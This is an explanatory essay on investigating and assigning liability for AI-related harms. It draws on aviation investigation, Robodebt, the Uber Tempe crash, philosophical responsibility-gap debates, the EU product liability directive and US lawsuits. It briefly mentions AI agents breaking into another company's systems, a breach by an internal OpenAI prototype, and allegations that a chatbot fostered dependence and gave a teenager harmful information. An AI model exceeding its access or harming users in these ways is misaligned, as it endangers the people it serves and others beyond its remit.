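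In aviation, countries must keep investigations into the causes of an accident separate from proceedings about blame or liability. This rule is in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains. Under the annex, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. The country where the accident happened normally leads, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. Investigators aim to produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year. AI supply chains can also cross several borders, but no similar agreement gives the country where the harm occurred access to a foreign developer.

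The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of the agency that regulates airlines. It can compel evidence, but it can't fine a company or order it to change anything, so its influence comes from published recommendations. Airlines, manufacturers and unions may contribute technical experts, but lawyers, insurers and claimants can't take part. Courts can't admit the board's conclusions about cause in a suit for damages, but they can use much of the factual evidence. Under a similar arrangement, the families in the dispatch case would lose little and gain a detailed account that they could not afford to produce.

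This model depends on good records. Turri (2026) notes in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* that aviation reports cover the full timeline from loading to disembarkation. The law also requires airliners to carry flight recorders. Without similar rules, a board investigating AI incidents would often have to rely on whatever the company happened to save.

A public inquiry can assign blame, as Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission did. Robodebt was a rule-based automated program, with no machine learning, that the government used mainly between 2015 and 2019 to look for overpaid welfare benefits. The program took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight,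 including those in which they had properly claimed benefits. The government then left that person to disprove the debt.

The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In July 2023 the royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way didn't comply with the law, but the scheme went ahead, and officials later misled the ombudsman investigating it. The commission also heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

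The government accepted nearly all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred individuals to other bodies for possible action. In 2024, the public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct a total of 97 times. The national anti-corruption commission declined to investigate the six people referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation, on top of A$112 million under an earlier settlement.

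The software behind Robodebt did what its designers intended, so even perfect logs would not have revealed the main cause of the harm. The evidence was in legal advice, emails and testimony, and obtaining it took an inquiry with legal powers. Such inquiries are slow and depend on politics; this one began in 2022, after an election brought in a new government.

### The GovAI recommendations

The September 2026 brief by GovAI addresses reporting and investigation together. It makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

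1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of actions to agents.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

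Independent investigation would probably make the biggest difference. GovAI acknowledges that voluntary inquiries into some recent incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, produced concrete lessons. But their limited scope left important questions open. A company that invites investigators in can decide what they may examine. A legal requirement would remove that choice if someone other than the company decides which incidents are serious enough to investigate.

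Attribution and data preservation should come first, because an independent investigator can do little without them. A preservation rule would be easier to justify for internal tests than for customer use. Test records usually contain much less private information, so the main objection to keeping them is the cost of storing the activity of thousands of agents. Legislators could limit that cost by requiring developers to keep complete records for a few months, and to keep them longer once anyone reports a suspected incident.

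The final recommendation addresses a weakness of the aviation model, which lets a company ignore a sound safety recommendation. A regulator that checks whether the company has fixed the problem could prevent this without turning the investigators into prosecutors.

### Whether to create a standing board

Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, recommends an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) supports a related idea, a legally mandated incident regime. It classes frontier AI development as "security-critical", alongside aviation, civilian nuclear power and some life-science research. A standing agency could start work within hours, whereas a public inquiry may begin years later. The agency would also gain experience with each case.

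An investigation could expose trade secrets or teach others how to repeat an attack, and developers could object to it for those reasons. These risks are mostly reasons to control who sees what. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, proposes sharing information according to people's roles. The public would learn whether access has been paused and who is investigating, while evaluators and officials would see much more. Investigators could examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, as Ezell and colleagues also suggest. The board should decide what to withhold from its published report, because a company could otherwise label anything embarrassing a security risk.

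An AI investigation board would have trouble hiring experts, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies it would investigate, and those companies can pay far more than a government. The NTSB has a similar difficulty and borrows experts from manufacturers. This works partly because its own staff can challenge them, and an AI board would need enough engineers of its own to do the same. Even then, it might not find what inside a model caused the harm, since developers sometimes can't either. It could still establish who approved an update, which tests they skipped and who had raised concerns, which would often be enough to prevent a repetition.

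The variety of AI harms is the best argument against having one board investigate them all. Turri notes that AI failures are closely tied to the setting, the data and the parts of the system involved. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle that caused similar harm, one after unexpected braking and the other after the vehicle misidentified a stop sign. A broad classification might treat these accidents as the same. A specialist in language models could also miss the difference in their causes, and would know even less about cardiac triage.

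Existing investigators already cover some of these settings. The NTSB, for example, investigated the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. It would make sense for these investigators to keep the lead and for a small AI board to lend them engineers and testing equipment and give them legal access to developers. In the dispatch case, health investigators would examine the delays and the deaths while the board's staff compared the two models. The board would lead only where no suitable body exists, such as when a developer's AI agents break into another company's systems.

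It would be less useful for harm without a distinct event, such as a gradual worsening of users' mental health. Public health researchers are better equipped to study such harm, though they would need access to much of the same data.

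## Who is responsible when many people contributed

Investigators can establish that a software update, a missing test and a discouraged override all contributed to a death. That finding doesn't settle who can fairly be blamed, or whether there is always someone to blame.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The standard argument for a responsibility gap comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

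1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in light of them. Responsibility therefore requires foresight and control.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something outside its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
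3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works. The manufacturer can't predict what it will do in a particular case. The operator often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information the operator lacks.
4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Matthias illustrates the ordinary case with a candle. If someone burns down his house while using the candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The case is different when a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built the lift correctly, but a system that learns by trial and error will inevitably make some errors. Matthias adds that society can't realistically give up such machines.

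The argument fits the dispatch case less well than the lift case. The tool's rankings changed because the developer updated the model, not because the model learned from calls, so the vendor could in principle have tested the new version before dispatchers used it. Part of the argument still applies, because nobody can read a neural network's knowledge as a list of rules. Testers have to run the network to see what it does, and they can't try every possible call.

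### Objections and replies

Matthias sets a very high standard for foresight. He dismisses statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost optimally, because it doesn't guarantee that a given lift will make no errors. But people routinely take responsibility for statistical risks. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in 200 can't say which patient will die, but must still answer for recommending the operation, warning the patient and preparing for complications. Similarly, the vendor can't foresee which call its tool will misjudge, but it can foresee that an update might make some rankings worse.

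Another objection is that people choose to build, sell and use the system, even if nobody controls a particular output. Matthias partly concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he replies that this differs from being responsible for what a lift does on a given day, and that there may be no safe alternative. The distinction is sound because even a careful decision can end in a death. Whether a safer alternative exists depends on the case. A rover on Mars has to avoid some obstacles by itself because radio signals take too long to arrive, but an ambulance service can have its dispatchers rank the calls.

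People who take on a role also accept responsibility for things they don't control in detail. Hart's sea captain, for example, was responsible for his passengers although he couldn't control the weather. A dog owner can't predict everything the dog will do, but should still answer for a bite. The reply to these examples is that a role brings duties to take care beforehand and to explain and make amends afterwards, but doesn't make someone blameworthy for harm that no reasonable care could have prevented.

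In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists. He argues that responsibility takes several forms. We can attribute an action to someone's character, ask someone for the reasons behind it, or hold someone to account by demanding repair or imposing a sanction. He thinks these practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology. A defender of Matthias could reply that this changes the subject, because finding someone who can explain a death doesn't show that anyone deserves blame for it.

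Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault and that society then shares the cost through taxes and insurance, but he worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common. Whether they do depends largely on how much care people take before and after they deploy the machines. If a company skipped an obvious test, not knowing the result doesn't excuse it.

### Many hands, retribution and the moral crumple zone

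Several other problems resemble Matthias's gap but need different remedies. One is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also raises. The political scientist Dennis Thompson described it in 1980 in work on public officials. He rejected the easy options of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming everyone equally. Instead, he proposed judging each official by what they contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion.

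Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that modern systems divide tasks among people and technology that affect one another, which makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. Robodebt showed that the problem can arise without machine learning. Good records can help trace responsibility where it exists, but they can't help in the same way if nobody had enough control to be responsible.

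The philosopher John Danaher described the retribution gap in 2016. After a serious harm, people often want to find someone who deserves punishment, but a robot isn't a suitable target, and the people who made it may not have done anything bad enough to deserve it. Compensation doesn't close this gap, because a bereaved family can be paid in full and still feel that nobody has answered for the death. Danaher warned that people might blame a scapegoat. According to a review in Jotwell, he has also described accountability gaps, in which there is nobody to give a public account of the harm. A thorough inquiry could close an accountability gap and still leave the retribution gap open.

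*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes blame that wrongly falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the technology. The operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame, much as the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling in a crash.

One of Madeleine Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have helped. Press coverage focused on human error, although managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage and chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their mistakes as the whole explanation.

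### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to monitor it and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines what each party contributed to the crash.

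The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle, switching several times. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

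The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. It gave Vasquez no warning during that second. By the time the second ended, the crash was unavoidable, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if doing so would only soften the impact. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

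Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

Uber's managers had removed several safeguards. About five months before the crash, they had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber also switched off the automatic emergency braking fitted by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, whenever Uber's own software was driving, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, this braking prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.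 Uber also rarely reviewed video of its operators, although it had identified 18 who broke its phone policy in the months before the crash.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their overreliance on automation as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona required no application or safety plan for tests with a person in the car.

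In *Death By Uber 4*, Green criticises the board for naming Vasquez as the cause and Uber as a mere contributor, after the board had explained why people lose vigilance in such a job. The criticism has some force. The board says it doesn't assign blame, but readers can easily interpret its ranking of causes as a ranking of blame. For example, NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) described Vasquez's failure as the "main cause".

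### Who faced charges

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest because they had worked with Uber, so they passed the case to the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons, and she returned the case to Maricopa. In the same letter, she wrote that the collision video probably didn't show events accurately and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen.

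Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program and that the show was playing on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and the governor suspended Uber's tests in the state.

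Matthias's responsibility gap explains little of the Uber case. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels the software gave Herzberg, but Uber knew that its experimental system would make mistakes. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks. The one-second delay was also a deliberate design choice rather than learned behavior.

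The crash is a much better example of many hands. Uber's engineers, managers and operator all contributed, as did the state, and the NTSB could separate their contributions because it had detailed data from the car. Prosecutors had a person to charge, so there was no obvious retribution gap. If the car had been empty, they would have had to look at the company's decisions or charge nobody.

Elish's idea fits only in part, because she defines the crumple zone by the operator's limited control, and Vasquez probably had enough control to prevent the death by paying attention. It was therefore fair to hold her responsible to some extent. But working emergency brakes might also have prevented the death, and Uber had given her a job that, as the NTSB notes, humans do very badly, then removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. She was still the only person who faced criminal charges. Responsibility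 isn't a fixed quantity, so blaming Uber's managers more wouldn't have required blaming Vasquez less.

### Responsibility in the dispatch case

The parties in the dispatch case controlled different things and could foresee different risks.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The content and timing of the update | An update can change how products built on the model behave | Whether it gave vendors notice and time to test |
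| Vendor | The design and testing of the tool | A wrong ranking could cost a life | Whether it tested cardiac calls on the new version |
| Ambulance managers | Whether to use the tool, how to staff the shift, and the rules on overrides | Dispatchers would come to trust the ranking | Whether anyone checked for delays, and whether staff could overrule the tool |
| Dispatcher | The order of crews on one shift | What callers said and the screen showed | Whether she ignored an obvious warning sign |

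The vendor's case shows that the size of the gap depends on how common the fault is. Suppose the updated model ranks typical cardiac calls too low 45% of the time. A test of just five such calls would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one error, so the vendor could hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable. Now suppose the fault affects only one call in 10,000. A test of 2,000 calls would miss it about 82% of the time. If the vendor ran that test and the managers watched for delays, nobody may deserve blame for the first death. That would be harder to say of the third, because by then the service had records of the earlier delays.

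The dispatcher is the person most at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone. Her name is on the call record, and the families may have heard her voice. Managers could say that the tool only advised and that a human made the final decision. That defence is fair only if she had the time and information to check the ranking and could overrule it without getting into trouble. If managers told staff to follow the ranking and criticised those who didn't, the managers bear most of the responsibility for her following it.

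### Naming a responsible person in advance

An organisation can reduce part of the gap in responsibility by giving someone clear duties before anything goes wrong. Suppose the ambulance service makes its medical director responsible for the ranking tool. The director then has to ask the vendor about updates, review how often dispatchers override the ranking, and decide when to switch it off. If a patient dies, investigators know whom to question first, and managers can't all say they thought someone else was monitoring the tool. Some faults also become easier to foresee because the director has a duty to look for them.

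The appointment doesn't close the whole gap. If a careful director misses a fault that no reasonable check would have found, she should explain what happened and help to put it right, but punishing her would be unjust. Her appointment also shouldn't excuse anyone else. The vendor still has to answer for its tests, and the service's chief executive still has to answer for whether the director had enough staff.

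A named person is merely a scapegoat if they lack the means to carry out their duties. Uber gave its head of operations the duties of a safety manager, but the NTSB found that this person lacked experience in safety management and had no safety division to rely on. Uber also relied on Vasquez as the main safeguard in an emergency while removing other protections. After the crash, Uber gave staff more of the control their responsibilities required. It put a second operator back in each car, installed cameras that alert both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away, and let any employee ask for a halt to testing over a safety concern.

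The ambulance service can check its arrangement by asking whether the medical director would have heard about the update before it went live, and whether she could have refused it or switched off the tool. If the vendor can change the model without notice and only the chief executive can suspend the ranking, the service has largely arranged for her to be blamed for a tool she can't control. A director offered the role on those terms should ask for the missing powers in writing and decline the role if she doesn't get them.

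## Who can be sued, and what must be proved

A family seeking compensation needs a defendant and a legal ground for the claim. Different grounds require different proof, but the family doesn't have to show that anyone deserves moral blame.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless to omit a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Courts seldom calculate these figures, but they often weigh the same factors.

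In a product liability claim, the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Lawyers often call this strict liability because even a careful manufacturer can be liable. But care often still matters when a court decides what counts as a defect. For example, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

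Strict liability in its purest form applies to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting or keeping wild animals. If a tiger escapes and injures someone, the owner pays however good the cage was, and the injured person doesn't have to show that anything was defective. Some lawyers want to extend this rule to advanced AI.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove | What the defendant usually disputes |
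|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, lack of reasonable care, causation, loss | Whether it took reasonable care |
| Product liability | Defect, causation, damage | Whether the product was defective |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The activity caused the harm | Whether the activity falls under the rule |

### The dispatch case under each ground

The families would probably start with the ambulance service, because it is the only organisation they know. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), where an ambulance took about 40 minutes to reach a woman with asthma, the English Court of Appeal held that the ambulance service owed her a duty of care once it had accepted the call. Some other legal systems give public services more protection from such claims. The families would normally sue the service, not the dispatcher, because employers are usually liable for their employees' carelessness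 at work. They would have to show a specific failure, such as managers discouraging overrides or nobody checking for delays after updates.

A negligence claim against the vendor would depend on how it tested the update. Suppose experts charge €50 to rank each test call, and an update has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault that would cause a loss of €3 million. The expected loss is €60,000. If the fault affects 45% of cardiac calls, a test of 500 calls would almost certainly reveal it. That test costs €25,000, less than the expected loss, so skipping it is careless by Hand's formula. If the fault affects one call in 10,000, the vendor needs about 30,000 test calls for a 95% chance of finding it. Those would cost €1.5 million, far more than the expected loss, so a vendor that decided against them would probably not be negligent.

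The developer is harder to sue for negligence. It may not have known that an ambulance service relied on its model, and it could argue that testing for emergency calls was the vendor's job. The families' best argument would be that the developer changed the model without giving vendors notice or time to test.

Under product liability, the common fault almost certainly makes the tool defective. It is less clear that the rare fault does, because nobody can reasonably expect a tool to rank every call correctly, and human dispatchers make mistakes too. Under strict liability for dangerous activities, the vendor would have to pay for harm caused by even the rare fault, but few courts would treat ranking phone calls as a dangerous activity like blasting.

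All three grounds require the families to prove causation. Suppose again that an earlier crew would have raised a patient's chance of survival from 25% to 40%. Of every 100 such patients, 75 die after the late response, and an earlier crew would have saved 15 of those 75. So there is a 20% chance that the delay caused any one of these deaths. A court that asks whether the delay more likely than not caused the death would reject every claim, although the fault caused 15 deaths among every 100 patients. Courts in France and some American states can instead award part of the damages for the lost chance of survival.

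### Whom the EU directive makes liable

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly defines software as a product. Its recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, state that this includes AI systems and applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet, so a vendor can't avoid the rules by arguing that it sells a service.

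The vendor is the manufacturer of the dispatch tool, and the developer's model is very likely a component of it. If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim the whole loss from either manufacturer, and the companies can then argue about how to share the cost. If the developer is outside the EU, the families can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A distributor becomes liable if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

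No contract can limit the injured person's rights under the directive, and national law can't cap the compensation. The directive would cover the ambulance service as a manufacturer only if the service had built the tool for its own use or substantially modified it. Otherwise, the families would have to sue it under national negligence law.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software, but the original makers are not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large AI company that publishes a model's weights free of charge. The European Union's recitals describe open-source software as software that anyone may freely run, change and redistribute, and some licences for published weights restrict these freedoms. A company may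 also publish weights to attract customers for its other services. Januschewsky, a software developer in Austria, expects in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that the business context will matter more than whether the software is free of charge. That seems right, but courts have not yet decided the question.

### Defects and later updates

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at what the public at large may expect, considering the product's purpose, its foreseeable use, any ability it has to keep learning, and its users' needs. If the product is meant to prevent harm, they also consider whether it failed to do so. The dispatch tool is arguably meant to prevent harm, which helps the families.

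Warnings alone can't make an unsafe product safe, so the vendor couldn't avoid liability by writing in the manual that rankings may contain errors. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm it causes, so Matthias's argument that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do is not a defence.

The families still need to show more than that the old version of the model made fewer mistakes, because under Article 7 the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make another one defective. They should argue that a tool that ranks 45% of cardiac calls too low is unsafe by any standard.

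Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. That defence would have defeated the families' claim, because the tool worked until the update. But the directive removes this defence for software and updates within the manufacturer's control, including another company's updates that the manufacturer authorises. A vendor that built its tool on the developer's model and agreed to receive new versions would struggle to deny authorising them. The same rule applies when a product lacks an update it needed to remain safe.

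The developer, as a component manufacturer, is not liable if the defect resulted from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of the company that made it. The developer might argue that its model was sound and that the vendor's prompts no longer suited it. Both companies could also try to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. That defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the company knew or could afford to find out. It would probably fail even for the fault that takes 30,000 test calls to find, because that fault can still be discovered.

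### How claimants get the evidence

Before the directive, the families in some countries would have had to prove a fault in software they had never seen. Article 9 lets a claimant who has made a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. The court can also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form, which would help a family that would otherwise receive a huge volume of logs.

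These orders apply to defendants. If the families sue only the vendor, the directive doesn't help them get records from the developer, so they have a good reason to sue both. They may need national procedural law to get the ambulance service's records. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's client alert, warns companies that in many EU countries legal professional privilege does not protect communications with their in-house lawyers. Emails in which an engineer asked the legal department about an untested update could therefore end up in court.

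The directive leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but eases it through rebuttable presumptions. A court must presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

The court must also presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from the defect. In complex cases, where defect or causation would be excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court must presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely. One example in the recitals is a claimant having to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

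The presumption about safety requirements also covers products that lack logging functions required by law. But the AI Act's logging requirement won't apply to the dispatch tool until December 2027, so families harmed before then would have to rely on the other presumptions.

The presumptions would probably spare the families from having to prove why the model ranked a call too low. They would help less with proving that the delay caused the deaths. A late ambulance is a typical cause of death in cardiac patients, so a court could presume that the defect killed them. The vendor could then use the survival figures to argue that each patient would probably have died anyway. How often such rebuttals succeed may matter more to families than the directive's rules on software.

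The claimant has three years to sue from when they know, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. This protects families who learn only later that software ranked the call, but the logs may be gone by then. The right to compensation normally expires 10 years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

### Losses outside the directive

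Only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. Compensation for grief or pain depends on national law.

People cannot claim under the directive for financial loss alone, privacy breaches or discrimination. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. Most of the people wrongly pursued under Robodebt lost money, so many of them would have had the same difficulty.

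Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI either, because Hugging Face is a company and used its data and servers for professional purposes. OpenAI also had a separate defence, because it had never put its internal prototype on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir's (2026) interview with the Italian MEP Brando Benifei, discusses harm that occurs during testing, before commercial release. Other liability laws may still apply in all these cases, but the claimant will usually have to prove fault.

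### When the directive takes effect

EU countries must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on 9 December under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to close this gap.

The old rules still apply to products already on the market, but an update can bring an older product under the new rules if it is a substantial modification. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and must also increase the risk or create a new hazard. The families would argue that replacing the model was a substantial modification. The more routine the vendor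 said the update was, the harder it would be to explain why nobody had tested for its effects.

Many countries will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria had published a draft but had no government bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

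A directive doesn't directly bind private companies. In a country that is late in implementing it, the families would generally have to sue under existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. If that weren't enough, the families might have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

Countries are also supposed to adopt the same level of protection, with limited exceptions. One exception lets them exclude the defence that science could not have discovered the defect, and Finland will continue to do so. Reed Smith also reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants to use that presumption. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows the proposed wording.

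### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive to help people whose claims depend on fault. It would have covered claims under national law against developers and deployers, including claims for discrimination or financial loss where national law compensates them.

A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, sometimes before the victim had sued. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. A second presumption would have linked the breach to what the system did. If the families proved that the ambulance service had failed to monitor the tool as the law required, and it was reasonably likely that this failure had influenced the low rankings, the court could have presumed that it did. The families would still have had to prove that the rankings caused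 the deaths.

The proposal would therefore have helped claimants mainly in claims against the ambulance service, which the product liability rules do not cover, and in cases where people lose money or suffer discrimination. It would not have introduced strict liability.

The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 about whether to bring it back. Socialists and Greens called for a new law, and the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Her argument is weak on compensation, because the AI Act lets authorities fine a company but gives a bereaved family no right to damages.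 Her stronger point is that parts of the existing rulebook are not yet in force, so nobody knows how well it works.

### Three American cases

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so product liability depends mostly on the law of each state. Courts there have had to decide whether software is a product.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had links to the company and its technology. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway declined to decide at that early stage that the words were speech. She let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned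 its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms. Judge Conway's order therefore remains the main legal result. Other claimants can cite it, but it doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned only whether the allegations could support a claim. No jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death. The settlement also left open when a supplier of the underlying technology, such as the developer in the dispatch case, must pay.

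In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued in a California state court that August. They allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing and designed ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence, and that ChatGPT gave their son harmful information. Their claims include negligence and strict product liability for defective design and inadequate warnings. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

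The pleadings show what a trial would have to examine, though they settle no point of law. Misuse is a weaker defence if the company could foresee it, and a chatbot company can easily foresee that teenagers will ignore its terms of use. Causation is harder to judge, because both sides can find support in the same long record of conversations. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

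*Benavides v. Tesla*, which went to a verdict, arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance system on when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee accepted that he was at fault and settled separately. The claimants argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much.

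In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla liable for defective design and failure to warn. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the company's total to nearly $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

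The verdict established that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when a distracted driver admits fault. After the Uber crash in Tempe, by contrast, only the operator faced charges. But juries don't explain how they divide fault, and a verdict on a system that requires a driver's attention is a poor guide to cases about systems that work alone. The verdict also depended on key crash data that Tesla had said it did not have, which the claimants' expert recovered from the car's computer.

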